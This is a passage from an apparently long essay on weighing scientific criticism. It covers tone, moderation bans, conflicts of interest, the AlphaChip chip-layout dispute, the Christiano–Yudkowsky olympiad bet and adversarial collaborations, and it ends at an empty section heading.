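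Gelman also discussed a 2005 paper that Fiske had written with Cuddy and Michael Norton. Nick Brown, one of the critics of the positivity ratio, had recalculated two of its test statistics, printed as 5.03 and 11.14, and got 1.8 and 3.3. A value of 1.8 is too small to be statistically significant. Fiske and her coauthors replied that correcting the errors did not change the paper's conclusion. Whether Brown's figures are right and whether critics are driving people out of psychology are separate questions, and the answer to one is not evidence about the other.

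Complaining about a critic's tone instead of answering the criticism can protect an error. A reader commenting on Fiske's column gave the example of PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Patients who doubted its results spent years asking for the data, and researchers described some of this activity as harassment. A tribunal ordered the release of anonymized data and found that the assessment of activist behaviour had been "grossly exaggerated". According to the commenter, the data showed that the treatments had not improved recovery rates by the trial's original criteria. The commenter added that people who urgently need an answer are often the least likely to ask for it gently, so a rule about tone mainly excludes them.

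Critics have options besides bluntness and silence, though people who defend blunt criticism sometimes write as if they didn't. Yarkoni himself says that it isn't acceptable to yell at people or call them idiots in public, and that a scientist who receives such abuse must still answer the objection. Gelman says he improved his own research after a critique that was poorly informed and "kinda rude", but that is easier for a tenured professor than for a graduate student. König and Jucks's experiment suggests that harsh critics also lose readers who would have accepted the same point from somebody else.

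### The ban of Said Achmiz from LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI where many alignment researchers discuss their work. In August 2025, its head administrator, Oliver Habryka, banned Said Achmiz, one of its best-known critical commenters, for three years. Habryka wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to comment differently. Moderators had first warned Achmiz eight years earlier, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months.

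Habryka objected to a pattern in Achmiz's comments more than to any single remark. Achmiz would ask an author for an example or a definition, dismiss the answer as inadequate, and deny that he was judging anyone. Habryka guessed that a good reply takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment, so one determined questioner can wear out almost any author, however good the post. Ignoring Achmiz was not much easier, because he had argued that readers should assume an author who fails to answer such requests is ignorant.

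Achmiz replied that Habryka had presented a disagreement about how to run a forum as a failure to learn. Habryka had compared him to someone who interrupts a seminar with easily answered questions. Achmiz invited readers to look up his requests for examples and count how many had received a ready answer. Anyone could check this, but an author may leave a question unanswered because they are irritated, not only because they have no answer. Habryka had also claimed that Achmiz made little effort to explain himself in one thread, and Achmiz pointed out that he had written almost 6,000 words there.

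Achmiz had less support when he said there were no straightforwardly true examples of a leading author naming him as a top reason for not posting. Habryka found a comment in which the writer Duncan Sabien told Achmiz that a particular essay was "not on LessWrong because of you, specifically". Achmiz accepted this example but doubted there would be a second.

Users disagreed in the comments under Habryka's post. Some thanked him, and one former reader said that fear of Achmiz was about an eighth of the reason they had drifted away. Others predicted that the forum would get less criticism rather than better criticism. One said that Achmiz had spoken for a larger, quieter group, who now knew that they might be banned next. Another said they were quitting in protest, and several supporters of the ban asked them to stay.

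One exchange was about how moderators should judge tone when aggression is veiled. Habryka had argued that offences that are harder to catch need harsher punishment, so if moderators catch one offence in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the offender gains. A user objected that such offences probably lead to more false accusations too, and that a harsher penalty makes each false accusation worse. Habryka agreed that his calculation had left this out.

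In May 2026, a friend of Achmiz published a reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, which points out that nobody says the critical commenters were wrong in the complaints Habryka quotes. One of Habryka's examples came from a thread about a post by Benjamin Hoffman that explained yeast. Hoffman said the explanation would enable a reader to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz disputed this and linked to cider-making instructions, according to which naive methods give poor results. Habryka listed that comment among Achmiz's insinuations without discussing whether it was true.

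The friend is right that Habryka's post doesn't settle the point about cider, but Habryka could conclude without settling it that Achmiz's way of arguing placed too great a burden on authors. A moderator judges how a commenter affects the forum, and someone can make correct objections in a way that drives authors away. When Raymond Arnold, another moderator, ruled on a quarrel between Achmiz and Sabien in 2023, he wrote that he was not deciding who was right in it, and he called most of Achmiz's comments reasonable and good.

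Correctness matters in deciding whether the ban was wise, because a forum loses more by removing a critic who is usually right. Habryka did not develop that part of the calculation much. But the ban is not evidence of whether the critic was right. Someone who wants to know whether a beginner can make decent cider from Hoffman's explanation has to look at the instructions, and will learn nothing from the length of the ban.

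The ban does affect how people should read the forum. Before August 2025, if a vague post drew no request for examples, that was weak evidence that readers had found it clear. It is weaker evidence now, because Achmiz can't ask and others may be afraid to. On a forum that tolerates harsh critics, by contrast, authors who expect a week of hostile questions may keep their best objections to a popular view to themselves.

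## Judging motives and conflicts of interest

Suppose the committee member finds out that one of the critic's former students has applied for the same job, which gives the critic an obvious reason to want the theorem to fail. In one note, the critic gives a counterexample to the lemma. In another, the critic says only that they have read the rest of the proof and found it beyond repair. The conflict of interest doesn't weaken the counterexample, because anyone with the right training can check it. But readers have to take the critic's word for the claim in the other note, and they now have less reason to do so.

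A conflict of interest weakens a criticism to the extent that the critic would have made it anyway. Suppose a specialist with no stake in the matter rejects 80% of unsound proofs and 20% of sound ones. A rejection from this specialist has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability that the proof is unsound from 20% to 50%. A specialist who hopes the proof will fail might reject 95% of unsound proofs and 70% of sound ones. The ratio is then about 1.4, and the probability rises only from 20% to 25%. But if the hostile specialist calls the proof sound, the ratio in its favour is 0.30/0.05, or 6, compared with 4 for a neutral specialist's approval.

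In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses *debunking* to mean rejecting someone's report by attributing a bias to them, and asks how often this can justify keeping a belief that the other person disputes. The critic's opponents may also be biased, since the candidate wants the job and committee members who have already argued for the candidate want to have been right. An onlooker who discounts only the critic's word will end up on the candidate's side without having learned anything about the lemma.

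### How much sponsorship changes drug studies

Medicine has the best measurements of how conflicts of interest affect research, because reports of drug trials usually declare who paid for them. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the updated review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

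That difference is real but modest, and some of it may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that look promising. Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual checks of trial quality, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. A reader who relied on a quality checklist would therefore miss whatever bias there is, because a sponsor can, for example, compare its drug with a poor alternative in an otherwise flawless trial.

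Reports of such effects can also make them sound larger than they are. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an odds ratio of 2.9 for results favouring the sponsor in trials funded entirely by industry, compared with trials that also had other funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) in the first group and 85 of 106 (80%) in the second, so trials in the first group were only about 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor. The odds ratio is much larger because unfavourable results were rare in both groups.

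In one area, the effect of sponsorship on results ran the other way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Academic researchers also have an interest in striking results, which are easier to publish. The comparison suggests that a sponsored paper's conclusions need closer scrutiny than its measurements, which can be read with ordinary care.

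### Doubt as a product

People usually have to guess at a critic's motives. The American tobacco companies are an exception, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents.

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. A few weeks later they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes were a cause and promising to pay for research. Earlier in 1953, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds had surveyed the evidence for the company and reported that clinical data tended to confirm the link. Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company, described the strategy in a 1969 document: "Doubt is our product". The companies only had to prolong the scientific argument, not win it, so an objection was useful to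 them whether or not it was correct.

The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. This was a reasonable objection to a correlation, and his fee didn't refute it, so scientists still had to answer it. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that because smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of such a trait. Anyone who understands ratios can check this argument without judging Fisher's character.

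### Criteria for harmful dissent

Some philosophers have tried to say when dissent does more harm than good to science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, give four conditions which, if all of them hold, are enough to make it harmful:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
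3. The dissenters will not tolerate risks to producers, such as needless regulation, and accept risks to the public instead.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Tobacco-funded research that broke the field's rules would meet all four conditions, because smokers and people around them risked cancer while the companies risked lost sales. None of the conditions refers to motive, which makes them easier to apply, since onlookers can't see motives. Most disputes in this survey don't meet the first condition. For example, a department that hires someone who published a false lemma doesn't endanger anyone's health.

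Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied, most fully in their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, that such criteria also fit honest critics. Scientists often disagree about what the standards are and how to apply them, and reasonable people disagree about how much risk is fair. For example, a statistician with no industry ties might think that toxicologists accept weak evidence, and demand stronger proof before calling a chemical dangerous. If the chemical is dangerous, the delay harms the public. The statistician also departs from the field's conventions, accepts more public risk than other people would, and doesn't live near the factory. The statistician therefore meets all four conditions but may still be right about the evidence.

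*On epistemically detrimental dissent* makes a related objection, that agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. It argues that the factors that matter are skewed research and effective ways of spreading it to the public. Onlookers can check for effective publicity fairly easily. An industry with a public relations firm, for example, can reach the public more effectively than a researcher who posts three notes about a lemma. But effective publicity doesn't make a claim false, so onlookers still have to find out whether the research is skewed.

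### A model with one biased source

A community might learn to discount a biased source without knowing anything about its motives. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) explores this with a simulation. It starts with diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that American doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomized trials with over 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and in the largest it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. Holman and Bruner attribute this mostly to marketing by companies whose salespeople repeated the same message whatever doctors told them.

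In the model, doctors choose between drug A, which works for 51% of patients, and drug B, which works for 50%. Each doctor estimates a drug's success rate as α/(α + β), where α and β are running totals of successes and failures. In every round, each doctor gives N patients the drug that looks better and shares the result. A company tests only drug B and reports success rates that are too high on average.

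In the first version, doctors give every report they receive equal weight, and they can never settle permanently on drug A, the better drug. Once they all use it, their only reports about drug B come from the company, and eventually a doctor switches because of the inflated figures. That doctor's honest results then correct the other doctors' beliefs about drug B, and the cycle starts again. Six doctors with few connections used drug A 42% of the time, compared with 63% when all six shared results with one another.

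The second version lets doctors choose whom to trust. Doctor i has a bin of balls for each source j, and gives that source a weight equal to its share of all the balls:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{b_{ij}}{\sum_k b_{ik}}$$

If source j reports s successes among N patients, the doctor adds only part of them to the totals:

$$\alpha \to \alpha + w_{ij}\,s, \qquad \beta \to \beta + w_{ij}\,(N-s)$$

The doctor also adjusts the number of balls:

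$$b_{ij} \to b_{ij} + \Lambda\,(1.96 - |t_{ij}|)$$

Here t is the gap between the reported rate and the doctor's own estimate, measured in standard errors, and Λ sets the speed of learning. A source loses balls if the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and gains them otherwise.

In a small example with no chance variation, there are two doctors and one company. Every bin starts with 10 balls, Λ is 1 and each report covers 500 patients. The doctors correctly estimate 51% for drug A and 50% for drug B, with the estimate for B based on 10,000 earlier patients. If the company claims 58%, t is 0.08/0.0221, or 3.62, and its bin loses 1.66 balls in the first round. The doctors' reports match expectations, and each doctor's bin gains 1.96 balls. The table follows one doctor in two separate runs.

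| After round | Company's weight if it claims 58% | Doctor's estimate for B | Company's weight if it claims 53% | Doctor's estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50.0% | 33% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26% | 50.1% | 31% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 14% | 50.3% | 27% | 50.1% |
| 7 | 0% | 50.4% | 24% | 50.3% |
| 47 | 0% | 50.4% | 20% | 51.0% |

The company that claims 58% loses its whole audience by round 7, before the estimate for drug B has reached 51%. The company that claims 53% is within the range the doctor expects, so it keeps gaining balls, though more slowly than the honest doctors do. In round 47 the estimate for B passes 51%, and the doctor switches to the worse drug. With 100 patients per report instead of 500, even the claim of 58% is only 1.62 standard errors away, and the company's bin grows.

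The full simulations had the same pattern. With a bias of eight percentage points, doctors who couldn't choose their sources almost never used the better drug, while those who could choose used it 80% of the time. Honest agents learn to discount the biased agent when the bias or the samples are large, but a small, steady bias can go unnoticed.

The rule compares each report with what the listener already believes, which is a serious drawback when judging critics. Suppose a whole field wrongly believed that drug B worked for 58% of patients, and one honest critic reported 50% from a trial of 500. The gap would be 3.58 standard errors, and the critic would lose 1.62 balls, almost as many as the lying company lost. Distrusting surprising sources therefore protects a community only if its beliefs are already roughly right. *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* describes a related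 model by James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor, in which people who distrust evidence from those they disagree with come to disagree about unrelated questions too.

### Google's paper on chip layout

In June 2021, *Nature* published a paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie, Jeff Dean and other Google researchers about a program that lays out computer chips. It decides where to put *macros*, large components such as blocks of memory, before other software fits in the small ones. The program uses reinforcement learning. It places the macros one at a time, gets a score for the finished layout, and adjusts its choices to improve later scores. According to the paper, the program took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers.

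The paper also reported that its method beat two older ones, the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing starts from any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps components, accepting some changes that make the layout worse so that it doesn't get stuck. Google later named its method AlphaChip.

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior researcher at Google, led a paper called *Stronger Baselines*, which argued that properly configured annealing did better than Google's method. It reported that Google's method needed 60% more wire than RePlAce on one public IBM circuit. An internal committee rejected the paper. Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, shortly after telling his team it would not publish their work, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Google said it had ended his employment "with cause". It also said the critique "did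 not meet our standards", according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*. Goldie told the *New York Times* that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied it, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*, and said Chatterjee had wanted transparency about the science. Chatterjee sued Google for wrongful termination.

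Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, tested the code that Google had released and found that annealing and commercial software outperformed it. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, compared their results with those in *Stronger Baselines* and concluded in *The False Dawn* (2023) that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting had "substantially undermined" the integrity of the *Nature* paper. He published a version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in November 2024.

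*Nature* attached a note to the paper on 20 September 2023, saying its editors were investigating concerns about the performance claims. The next day it retracted an article by Andrew Kahng that had praised the work, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the addendum disclosed that the study had used coordinates from commercial design software, which the original paper had not mentioned.

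Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say in *That Chip Has Sailed* that *Nature* found entirely in their favour, and they quote an editor's message that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov took the opposite view, that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed (quoted in Data Center Dynamics, *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*).

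### What each side stood to gain

Both sides have used motives as arguments. Goldie and colleagues write that Markov didn't disclose that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, or that he had co-authored *Stronger Baselines*, one of the two critical studies he was assessing. An April 2024 version of Markov's preprint does name the job, in a note about the author, so the first charge could apply only to other versions. The second charge matters more, because he presented the agreement between separate teams as a reason to trust their findings. *Stronger Baselines* and Markov's review should count as one source, though Kahng's group produced its own data.

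| Party | Interest | What points the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean | It is their result, and the method's core developers later started a company based on its ideas | Google would lose money by using bad layouts |
| Chatterjee | He led the rejected critique and sued Google | He objected before there was a lawsuit |
| Kahng | He co-wrote RePlAce and supervised Markov's doctorate | He reviewed the paper for *Nature*, praised it in print and had to retract the praise |
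| Markov | He works for Synopsys and co-wrote the critique | He cites public data that others can rerun |
| *Nature* | It published the paper | It would suffer more from defending a bad one |

Interests may also keep people silent. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that some experts didn't want to speak openly, given Google's power to distribute research resources to academics. The number of chip designers who have publicly criticized the paper is therefore a poor guide to how many doubt it.

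Both sides have so many interests that an onlooker can't settle the dispute by finding a party with none. Much of the dispute doesn't depend on anybody's word, but where it does, Kahng's probably deserves the most weight, because he lost something by changing his mind. Communications of the ACM quotes Patrick Madden, a chip-design academic at Binghamton University, as calling the San Diego test "a sincere best effort".

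### Which points anyone can test

Goldie and colleagues objected that the 2023 test had not run their method as the *Nature* paper described. They compared leaving out *pre-training*, in which the program first practises on other chips, to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. A competitor's employee or a neutral referee could have made the same objections, and each objection was specific enough for Kahng's group to act on. The group ran a much larger test and described it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

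| Google's objection to the 2023 test | The new test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the model that Google had pre-trained on 20 chip blocks and released | The group's own pre-training sometimes failed |
| 26 data-collecting processes instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | 256 processes, still 8 processors | Whether the original set-up would do better, though Google's guidance suggests not |
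| Training stopped too early | Up to twice as long, with repeat runs after failures | Some runs still failed |
| Outdated 45- and 12-nanometre chip technology | Added 7-nanometre designs | No tests on Google's own AI chips |
| No peer review | Two rounds of review at a journal | Nothing |

In their table, Cheng and colleagues list the remaining gap for every objection as "None". That seems too strong for the middle rows, and they call for more work on pre-training at scale in their conclusion. But they did answer the main complaint, because this time AlphaChip started from Google's pre-trained model.

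The results depend somewhat on the measure. AlphaChip's training score, on which lower is better, is

$$\text{cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

On a 7-nanometre design that Google had made public, AlphaChip scored 0.761 (lower is better). Google had published a score of 0.787 for the same design, so this result is good evidence that the group ran the program properly. Annealing scored 0.750, but repeated AlphaChip runs on a similar design varied by about 0.010, so the difference between the AlphaChip and annealing scores proves little on its own. However, annealing's layout also needed 14% less wire by a standard estimate, and it took 11 hours on one ordinary server instead of 55 hours on a cluster with eight graphics processors.

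Across nine other combinations of design and chip technology, annealing had a better cost-function score than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better on one measure of signal timing in most cases (six by the group's count, though their table seems to show five). A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine and usually finished within about an hour. That program had existed since 2019, which answers another Google complaint, that the critics were comparing AlphaChip with newer software.

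Some of these results go against the interests of the people who reported them. RePlAce, Kahng's own program, had a worse cost than AlphaChip in all nine cases, though it needed less wire in six. The group also withdrew support for one of its earlier criticisms. In 2023 it had found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter when the program used the coordinates that *Nature*'s addendum later disclosed. The new test found no such benefit, and neither had an experiment by Goldie and colleagues. The original paper should have mentioned the coordinates, but they don't seem to explain its results.

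Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have since reproduced the annealing results, so readers can accept them without trusting Kahng or knowing where Markov works. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the claims in *Nature*.

### Where the interests still matter

No outsider can test the comparison at the centre of the *Nature* paper, because it used blocks of Google's own AI chips, which the company has not released. Goldie and colleagues describe a comparison from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts without knowing which method had made them. They report that AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 of 20 blocks, with 4 losses and 3 ties, and another on 15, with 1 loss and 4 ties. They say that the software licences forbid a public comparison. The procedure sounds careful, but readers cannot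 check the authors' account, so here the authors' interest is a good reason to give the result less weight than that of a public test.

Google's use of the method is somewhat better evidence. Google says it used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips, and that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not spoil a multibillion-dollar project to protect a research paper. This is also an argument from motive, and it is fairly convincing. It supports the claim that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing would have done worse, because a chip team can be satisfied with a layout without trying every alternative.

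The allegation of fraud is even harder to test from outside, because it concerns what people knew and intended. A method may lose to annealing on public designs for many honest reasons, such as a badly configured baseline in the original study. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The investigator worked for the company Chatterjee was suing, so the statement deserves the same skepticism as any other testimony from an interested party. But the people who allege fraud still have to provide evidence of it, which the layout tests don't do.

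As of 2026, *Nature* has not retracted the paper, which now has an addendum. Outsiders have good reason to believe that the version of AlphaChip Google released is no better overall than well-run annealing on public designs, and that it uses far more computing power. They still don't know whether AlphaChip was better on Google's own chips in 2020.

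## Getting both sides to agree on a test

Kahng's group ran its second test of AlphaChip to answer Google's complaints about how the group had trained the program for the first. If the two sides had agreed on the training procedure beforehand, the losing side might still have disliked the result, but it would have been much harder for them to argue that the test was the wrong one.

Opponents can agree on a test by making a bet or by designing a study together. A bet takes less work. The two sides name an outcome that anyone can see, set a date, and each state a probability. A bet compares two people who disagree, unlike a replication market, which pools the opinions of many traders.

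### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who thought little of Landry's essay, was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps more likely. They looked for an upcoming event they disagreed about and found the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students attempt six hard problems.

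*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

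In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). According to a researcher's statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, and no internet or other tools. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. According to a comment under his post, a prediction market on the question paid out for "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

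Even this simple bet needed some interpretation. The AI contest that inspired it required the winning program to be open-source, but Yudkowsky had set that condition aside in 2021. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes terms, apparently Christiano's, that allow proofs in ordinary language as well as computer-checked ones. Without such clarifications, the two men could have disagreed in the summer of 2025 about whether the medal counted.

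The result should change an onlooker's relative trust in the two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The table uses forecasts of exactly 8% and 16% and starts with equal trust in each forecaster.

| Outcome by 2025 | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Likelihood ratio | Share of trust in Yudkowsky afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour | 67% |
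| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 in Christiano's favour | 48% |

A ratio of 2 is small, but it is still too high for judging the wider dispute, because it is calculated as if each man's number followed from his whole view of AI. Christiano pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and that he had never worked on getting machines to prove theorems. One reader suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would move 50% only to 51%. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote.

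Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely. The prediction market stood at 58% in early 2022 before a reader bet it down to 40%. Someone who believed the lower figure would have outscored Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5 and Christiano by a factor of 5. Onlookers who compare only the two bettors can miss that a third view did better than both.

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, but by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He also said the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence or with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. He and Yudkowsky had looked for bets on such questions and found none. Yudkowsky named some events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as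 the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could collect before the catastrophe he predicted.

By 2025, one commenter had lost track of which views the bet was supposed to distinguish. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of a separate wager described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked how winning such a bet could change people's minds. Part of the answer is to make more bets. If the bets were independent and each win doubled the odds that the winning side was right, one side would need to win five in a row to raise an onlooker's trust from 50% to above 95%.

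The two sides can also bet on something closer to the dispute. In the hiring case, the critic might say with 90% confidence that a computer search will find a counterexample to the lemma among small cases. A counterexample would show that the lemma is false as stated. If the search finds nothing, an onlooker who had given the critic a 20% chance of being right about the lemma would lower that to about 2%. A bet on whether the candidate will issue a correction would be much worse, because the candidate can decide the outcome.

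### How opponents design a study together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each of them. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published instructions for the method based on their own attempt. They called the method new, but printed an *Erratum* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) four months later, after the psychologist Edwin Locke told them he had arbitrated a similar project in the 1980s.

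Later guidance has added to the original instructions without changing them much. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock run a project at the University of Pennsylvania that helps opposing scientists design joint research, as Penn Today's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* describes. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, collected advice from 29 scholars who had tried the method. Combining this advice with the 2001 instructions gives roughly the following procedure:

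1. The opponents work out exactly what they disagree about. If they dispute unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
2. Each side writes down its predictions, the results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
3. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter keeps the written predictions, settles disputes about the design and controls the data.
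4. They fix the methods and analysis before collecting data, and register the plan so that others can compare it with the final paper.
5. They accept that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
6. They publish together. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, with a length limit agreed in advance.

The arbiter can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. This gives someone who dislikes the early results a reason to stay. Isch and colleagues' respondents also recommended signing an agreement at the start, "almost as a contract", and involving junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory.

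The 2001 project shows how the steps work. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

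Other psychologists found that the error disappeared when they asked how many out of 200 such women fitted each description. Kahneman and Tversky answered that it came back when each person judged only one description and could not compare the two. Ralph Hertwig suspected that people were misreading the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, and some people may have read "bank tellers and active feminists" in the same way. He predicted that the error would disappear with the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsier but harder to misread, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers collected the data as arbiter.

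Each number below is the average estimate of how many out of 100 people like Linda fit the description. Separate groups of students answered for each phrase.

| Experiment | Other descriptions to judge | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, agreed by both | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
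| 3, proposed by Kahneman | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, Hertwig's phrase produced as large an error as the plain "and". Hertwig then proposed removing the extra description, and the error disappeared for his phrase but not for "and". When Kahneman put several extra descriptions back, the error returned. Neither man had predicted this pattern. A second story, about a man named James, had produced no error in the first experiment.

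Hertwig then accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions. But they interpreted the same numbers differently. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively rejected the ambiguity explanation, whereas Hertwig thought it was too early to rule out a role for ambiguity when people compare several descriptions. Mellers and colleagues write in the article that they disagreed at the start and still disagreed at the end. The exchange did narrow the disagreement, and Kahneman listed further experiments that might settle it.

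### Income and happiness

Kahneman took part in a more successful collaboration two decades later. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton had analysed more than 450,000 survey responses and reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments to report how they felt, and collected about 1.7 million answers.

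Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, started by agreeing that both results were sound and that they owed readers an explanation. They also agreed that Killingsworth's method measured happiness better. Mellers again mediated. They hypothesized that happiness levels off only among unhappy people, and looked for the levelling-off in Killingsworth's data at the 2010 study's income threshold, adjusted for inflation.

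The table shows how steeply happiness rises with the logarithm of income, a scale on which each doubling of income is an equal step. The 5th percentile represents the least happy people in each income group.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

The slope falls nearly to zero above $100,000 for the least happy 15–20%, but hardly changes for people in the middle. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that beyond that income, the remaining unhappiness comes from things money can't relieve, such as bereavement or depression.

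They then explained why this hadn't shown up in either earlier study. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before, and people with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on the positive ones. Such questions can separate unhappy people from everyone else, but not fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compared them to a memory test that most healthy people pass easily, which can measure dementia but not intelligence. Killingsworth's own mistake was to look only at averages, which rose steadily with income even though happiness was rising at different rates in different groups.

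"Which study is right?" would have been the wrong question for an onlooker to ask in 2022. But this project was easier than most because the opponents reanalysed data one of them already had instead of running a new experiment, and they say they were also lucky. Deaton did not take part, and according to a note on the paper, readers should not assume that he agrees. The joint analysis also found that happiness rises faster above $100,000 among the happiest people. That result needs confirmation, because nobody had predicted it and the statistical evidence was much weaker than for the levelling-off. All these effects are small, since median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

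### Two theories of consciousness

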